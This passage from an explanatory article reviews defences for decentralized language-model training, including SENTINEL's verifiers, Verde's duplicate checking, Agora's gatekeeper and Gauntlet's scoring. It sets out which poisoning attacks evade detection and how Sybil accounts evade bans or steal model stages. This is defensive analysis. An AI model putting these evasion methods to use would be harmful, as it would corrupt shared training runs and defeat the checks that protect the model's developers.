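The verifier counts each worker's mild violations and bans the worker when the count reaches five, but it takes one off the count after 100 clean steps in a row. A deviation 100 times the threshold brings an immediate ban.

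The tainted mark helps only if a verifier has caught the first offender. In the example above, nobody flags stage 1, so the worker at stage 3 still gets the violation. Forgiveness protects against such errors only if they are rare. If an honest worker had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it would on average receive a violation every 100 steps but need about 173 steps to complete 100 clean ones in a row, so it would slowly drift towards a ban. SENTINEL made no false accusations in a test without attackers, so its false alarm rate must have been lower, but that test lasted 5,000 steps and Agora's run took 60,000.

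### How well SENTINEL works

Dolatabadi and colleagues report F1 scores above 90% in their introduction and above 85% in their conclusion. The detailed results vary more than either summary suggests:

| Attack | Parameters | Workers | Attackers caught | Accused who were guilty | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers as activations | 0.6 billion | 128 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.6 billion | 128 | 92.3% | 83.7% | 87.8% |
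| Mixture of activation attacks | 4 billion | 176 | 68.6% | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 1.2 billion | 64 | 100% | 37.5% | 54.5% |
| Activations with added noise | 1.2 billion | 64 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients with reversed signs | 0.6 billion | 128 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages for the mixture of attacks on the smallest model are consistent with catching 36 of 39 attackers and banning 7 honest workers. In the test with outdated activations, five of every eight banned workers were honest. In another test, with 256 workers on the smallest model, the F1 score was 100% against random numbers but 40.8% against added noise.

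The attacks that SENTINEL misses do much less damage than the ones it catches. Flipping the signs of some gradient values went undetected, and the worst of these attacks raised the model's loss from 3.82 to 3.99. When attackers sent zeros as activations and there were no verifiers, the loss reached 11.76, the same as guessing at random among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an attacker who stays below the threshold can shift the final model only by an amount proportional to the threshold.

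This reassurance covers only attempts to disrupt training, and the researchers leave defending against backdoors to other methods. Coordinated attackers are also more dangerous. False accusations rose significantly when more than about 60% of the malicious workers attacked at the same moment.

### Doing the work twice

A more direct way to check a worker is to give a second worker the same job and compare the results, as Lin Lu and others proposed for pipelines in 2024. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that this catches every attack but processes only 6,483 tokens per second. They report 12,966 for SENTINEL, which had an F1 score of 89.5% on the same mixture of attacks. The lower speed is exactly half the higher one, so it seems to have been calculated by assuming that half the workers repeat the other half's work.

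If two workers return different results for the same task, at least one of them is wrong, but the results alone don't show which. Verde, a system that Arasu Arun and others published in 2025, identifies which. If two workers disagree after 1,024 steps, a referee compares their records at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough to find the first step where they differ. The referee then narrows the dispute to a single operation in that step and reruns it.

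Anybody can repeat that operation, so the verdict is much better evidence than an unusual distance from a moving average. The method also doesn't require an honest majority, because one honest worker is enough to expose a false result. Honest workers with different chips must get exactly the same numbers, which Verde ensures by fixing the order of the arithmetic. Unlike proof-of-learning, this leaves no tolerance for an attacker to exploit.

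The organisers could save effort by repeating only a random sample of the work. That would work against free riders, who fake many steps, but Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that some attacks ruin a model within a few steps, before a random check is likely to catch them.

Lidin and colleagues object instead that exact checking leaves no room for participants who improve on the instructions. A project that wants evidence as strong as Verde's would have to forbid the experiments that Gauntlet rewards.

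Duplicate work also fails if one person controls both workers, because both can return the same false result. An attacker with 10% of the accounts would control both workers in a random pair about 1% of the time, and one with 40% would do so 16% of the time.

### Coming back under a new name

Sybil identities also make bans easy to evade. Gauntlet's first run required no approval or identification. A new account starts with a score of zero, so a participant whose score has fallen close to zero loses little by registering again.

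Squaring the scores is meant to discourage people from running many accounts. Suppose one strong account ends up 10 points above the lowest score, which gives it a weight of 100 in the payments. If its owner split the same hardware among ten accounts that each ended up 1 point above the lowest, their combined weight would be only 10. But if each ended up 4 points above, their combined weight would be 160, and the owner would earn more by splitting. In this example, the rule works only if splitting cuts each account's lead over the lowest score by more than about two-thirds.

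Agora instead uses a gatekeeper called the Authorizer, which tests whether a machine is powerful enough, has a good connection and runs an unmodified version of the software. It then assigns the machine to a stage and gives it a signed credential that soon expires. Other machines can check the signature themselves, and the organisers can ban a machine, or every machine under one identity, by refusing to renew credentials.

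Anyone who obtained a new identity would have to queue again. Agora had places for about 60 outside machines at a time, and 612 network addresses sent more than 3.3 million requests to join. Only 208 of those addresses got in, after a median wait of 5.8 hours. A newcomer then usually spent 500 steps catching up, about eight hours at the run's average speed, before its version of the model counted towards the average. These delays are a nuisance for a free rider but would hardly stop a determined saboteur.

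Leaving and rejoining is not suspicious in itself. Of the 208 addresses that joined the training, 106 joined more than once, and a machine that misses two of three averaging rounds shuts itself down and may rejoin. The number of addresses also doesn't show how many people took part, since one person can use several. About two-thirds of the way through, many outside machines left at once, and the model's error rose briefly. Avraham and colleagues suggest that such departures could reflect one operator's decision, an outage at a hosting company or a network fault. Losing contact with a machine isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

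The software check is also hard to interpret as evidence. Fewer than 0.5% of rejections had causes such as an unreachable machine, an invalid access token, or an outdated or modified program. This group would include both people who forgot to install the latest version and people who tampered with the program.

Extra identities are most dangerous to methods that count heads. SENTINEL assumes that fewer than half of the workers at every stage are malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that this holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if the organisers assign workers to stages at random and the number of malicious workers, *b*, satisfies

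$$b\le\frac{dp}{2}-p\sqrt{\frac d2\ln\frac p\epsilon}$$

where *p* is the number of stages and *d* is the number of workers at each. With 16 stages of 100 workers and a 1% risk of failure, the formula allows about 490 malicious workers out of 1,600. With 16 stages of eight, the main set-up in their experiments, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. (It is a cautious formula, since three attackers could never make up half of a stage of eight.) One person with several hundred accounts could use up the whole allowance in the larger network.

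Someone could also steal the model by joining under many identities, copying a different stage each time and assembling the pieces. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes to prevent this by scrambling the numbers that pass between stages. In a toy version, one stage multiplies its output by 3 and the next divides its input by 3, so the model works as before. If the factor later changes to 5, a stage copied earlier no longer fits one copied later. The experiments simulated this on a single machine, and the protection weakens if a large share of participants is dishonest.

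### Trusting the people who run it

Anyone may join these projects, but a few operators hold the important positions. In Gauntlet's first run, the validator with the most money at stake supplied both the list of 15 selected participants and the saved models that newcomers started from. The updates were public, so other people could repeat the validator's loss tests if they knew which text it had used.

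SENTINEL's verifiers are harder to check. Workers depend on them for every message, and a dishonest verifier could report a deviation that never happened. A worker would need signed copies of the messages to refute the report, much as clients do in TAPAS. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the organisers to run the verifiers, and they leave the risks of giving the job to volunteers for later work.

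In the Agora run, Pluralis Research, which developed the system, ran the first and last stages and the gatekeeper itself. Its machines also did all the averaging, because an unreliable volunteer in that role could have left part of the model unaveraged.

In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor amid a dispute over who controls the payments, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of the network and suspending token payments to the company's projects. Dare and Steeves had both worked on the Gauntlet paper. Steeves denied being able to suspend the payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). The dispute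 involves a weakness that Gauntlet's scores cannot fix. Gauntlet influences participants mainly through payments, so anyone who could stop the payments could penalise all participants at once, whatever their scores.
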